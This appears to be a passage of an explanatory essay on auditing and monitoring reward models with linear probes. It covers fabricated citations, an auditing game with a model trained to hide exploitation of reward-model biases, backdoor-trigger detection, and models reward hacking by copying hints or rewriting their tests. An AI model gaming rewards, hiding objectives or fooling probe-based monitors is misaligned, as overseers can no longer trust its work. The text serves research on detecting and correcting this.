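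To patch, the auditor copies the hidden states at the citation's tokens from the real version into the fabricated one. In medicine, this restores nearly all of the lost score at layer 4 but almost none at layer 28, because by then the model has moved the relevant information to later tokens. In the other fields, patching has almost no effect at any of the three layers, so there is no sign of two large effects canceling each other.

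The auditor can report that the reward model distinguishes many fabricated citations from real ones in all ten fields but penalizes the fabricated ones only in medicine. The evidence doesn't cover books, court cases or other languages. It also doesn't show that the model could distinguish an invented paper from a real but obscure one.

Six months later, the company trains the reward model on 20,000 new comparisons. A fresh probe still has an AUROC of 0.88, but real citations now score 0.15 points lower than fabricated ones on average. The auditor could not detect this change from the probe's accuracy and found it only by running the pairs again.

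### Finding a concept to test

This procedure works only for concepts that the auditor has thought of. Discovering what to test is harder, and in 2025 Anthropic ran an auditing game about that problem. The company trained a language model to exploit 52 fictional biases of reward models, and then trained it further to hide this. Researchers had to work out the model's hidden objective. One of the fictional biases was that reward models give recipes higher scores for including chocolate, even when it is completely inappropriate.

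*Diff Mining* (2026) later applied its own method to the model from this game. The method compares the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before and after fine-tuning, and looks for tokens whose scores have changed. "Chocolate" stood out, as did "Kotlin", a programming language that features in another of the biases. Several top tokens were versions of "AI", which matches the common theme.

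Anyone could easily have trained a probe for chocolate, but nobody would have had a reason to. Once a method like this suggests chocolate, an auditor can test that suggestion with pairs of recipes. The game concerned a policy with false beliefs about reward models, so it is not evidence about how well auditors can find biases in a reward model itself.

### A monitor needs less than an audit

A monitor checks a model's activations while the model is in use and flags suspicious cases. For this purpose, the probe's output only has to correlate reliably with what the monitor is meant to detect, whether or not the model uses that information.

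Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 study of models that behaved normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt. Researchers computed a direction from pairs of short exchanges in which the model answered yes or no to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The pairs contained neither the trigger nor the bad behavior, yet the direction identified triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99. The researchers suggested that triggered and ordinary inputs were so far apart that many directions would separate them. The direction is therefore good for detecting triggered cases but provides only weak evidence about how the trigger works.

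An ignored concept can still be useful. The company in the invented case could run the citation probe on every answer and send suspicious ones to a librarian, even in fields where fabrication doesn't affect the score. But the probe partly detects unfamiliar papers, so it would tend to flag real papers published after the network's training data ended. Further training could also change what the policy writes without changing the probe's output, because nothing in the model requires the two to change together. Monitoring a concept that the model uses is somewhat safer, although new behavior could still arise without involving that concept.

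A monitor also has to be better than reading the output. In 2026 an independent researcher trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic with a faulty checker that also accepted a particular wrong answer given as a hint in the prompt. Within about five training steps, the model stopped calculating and copied the hint every time. A linear probe on the activations detected the copying with an AUROC of 0.998, but checking whether the answer matched the hint was right 100% of the time, and the size of the answer alone had an AUROC of 0.98. Before the model began its answer, when a warning would have been most useful, the probe's AUROC was only 0.565.

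The researcher then tried to produce a less obvious hack by requiring the model to show its steps. The model never learned to fake them and became better at arithmetic instead. The researcher tested only one small model and ran each experiment once, but the comparison applies to other monitors too. In Wu and Tang's study, a direction for taking shortcuts separated cheating programs from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.97, while directions for verbosity, formality and code style scored only 0.51 to 0.57. But the programs cheated by rewriting the test code, which anyone could have seen in the output.

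Probes are more useful when checking the output is difficult or expensive. Even citations can be hard to check automatically. Naboulsi's automatic database search agreed with human labels on only 46% of a sample, partly because the databases don't contain every real work. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to find factual errors in answers from Gemma 3 12B. The probe that classified claims had an AUROC of 0.94 on the validation data. On new answers from the model after further training, the full monitor found 56 to 61% of the errors, and 85 to 88% of its warnings were correct. The monitor could help an auditor choose which answers to check, but it would miss a large share of the errors.

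### Repairing the head

If a reward model encodes a harm but ignores it, a developer can try to make the score depend on it. A simple way is to subtract a probe's output from the reward:

R′ = R − λS

Here S is the probe's score for the harm and λ sets the size of the penalty. If S = p · h + c, where h is the final hidden state, then

R′ = (w − λp) · h + (b − λc)

so subtracting the probe's output is the same as giving the reward head new weights.

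Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, tried this approach with a sycophancy probe on the activations of the reward model UltraRM. They set λ so that the penalty varied about three quarters as much as the original reward. A chat model wrote up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems, sometimes after the user had said that they liked or disliked the poem, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring comment. Choosing from more comments made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion under the original reward, but less under the reward with the penalty. The researchers didn't train a policy against the new reward.

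The choice of direction matters for repair as well as for erasure. In the earlier example with w = (1, 0) and Δ = (0, 1), the best truth probe pointed along (−0.8, 1). Adding that direction to the head gives weights of (0.2, 1). True answers now score 1 point higher on average, but the first coordinate, which might have measured helpfulness, affects the score only a fifth as much as before. Adding Δ instead gives (1, 1), which produces the same average gap between true and false answers and leaves the first weight unchanged.

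A developer can also retrain the head. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) argued for a similar repair, which freezes a classifier's network and retrains the last layer on a small dataset with equal numbers of each combination of label and misleading cue. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They found that it could improve accuracy on the hardest groups, but that the classifiers could still rely on misleading cues. For a reward model, the new training set would include the audit's pairs, with the honest version preferred, alongside ordinary comparisons to preserve the rest of the score. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* trains the whole reward model, not just the head, on pairs written by a language model.

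Erasure is the fix for an unwanted bias that the head does use. Fein and colleagues tested their length correction on open-ended chat prompts with 64 candidate answers each. The correction cut the average strength of the correlation between length and reward among answers to the same prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. They fitted a new length direction to chat data for this test instead of reusing the one from arithmetic, because the best direction depends on the data.

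### When a policy trains against the probe

Once a probe's output is part of the reward, training pushes the policy toward whatever gets a good probe score, even when the probe is wrong. Suppose the company in the invented case subtracts 0.3 times the citation probe's score from the reward, and fabricated papers score 2 points higher on the probe than real ones. Fabricating a paper then loses about 0.6 points, which is more than the 0.4 points gained from an extra citation. But if obscure real papers score 1.2 points higher than famous ones, citing them loses 0.36 points relative to citing famous ones. The policy could then learn to cite famous papers even when they are irrelevant.

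Experiments with other imperfect rewards show how severe this problem can become. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained models against an automatic checker that accepted some wrong answers. The share of answers it accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the problem developed more slowly with a Bradley-Terry reward, with quality improving at first and then steadily declining.

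One precaution is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the original model instead of on the policy. The policy can then raise its reward only by changing its text, not by changing the activations that the probe reads. Prasad and colleagues did this in a system that rewarded Gemma for retracting or correcting its errors. The full system reduced factual errors by 58%, but only 10 percentage points of that came from the policy making fewer errors initially. The rest depended on the monitor and the corrections it prompted. Rewards from the probes cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for rewards from a large language model with web search.

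Prasad and colleagues warn that more training might still defeat the safeguard. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which also uses a frozen model, tests an additional precaution. Several probes score each output, and the training guards against the worst case among them. This would help less if the probes all made the same mistake, such as treating obscure papers as fabricated.

Wu and Tang used a concept direction in training small coding models that could rewrite their own tests. Without a penalty, Phi-4-mini cheated on 99.9% of problems. Reducing the reward for answers with high shortcut scores cut this to 24.9%, while projecting the direction out as the model wrote its answers cut it only to 72.3%. The share of problems the model solved honestly rose from 1.2% to 12.0%, still below the 15.2% it reached when it could not cheat during training.

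Wu and Tang counted cheating from the programs themselves and measured honest solutions with tests that the model couldn't alter. Without these independent measurements, they couldn't have told whether the model was cheating less or just getting lower shortcut scores. An equivalent check for the citation probe would be to have a librarian review a sample of the policy's citations throughout training, and to stop training if the probe's scores keep improving while the share of real, relevant citations does not.
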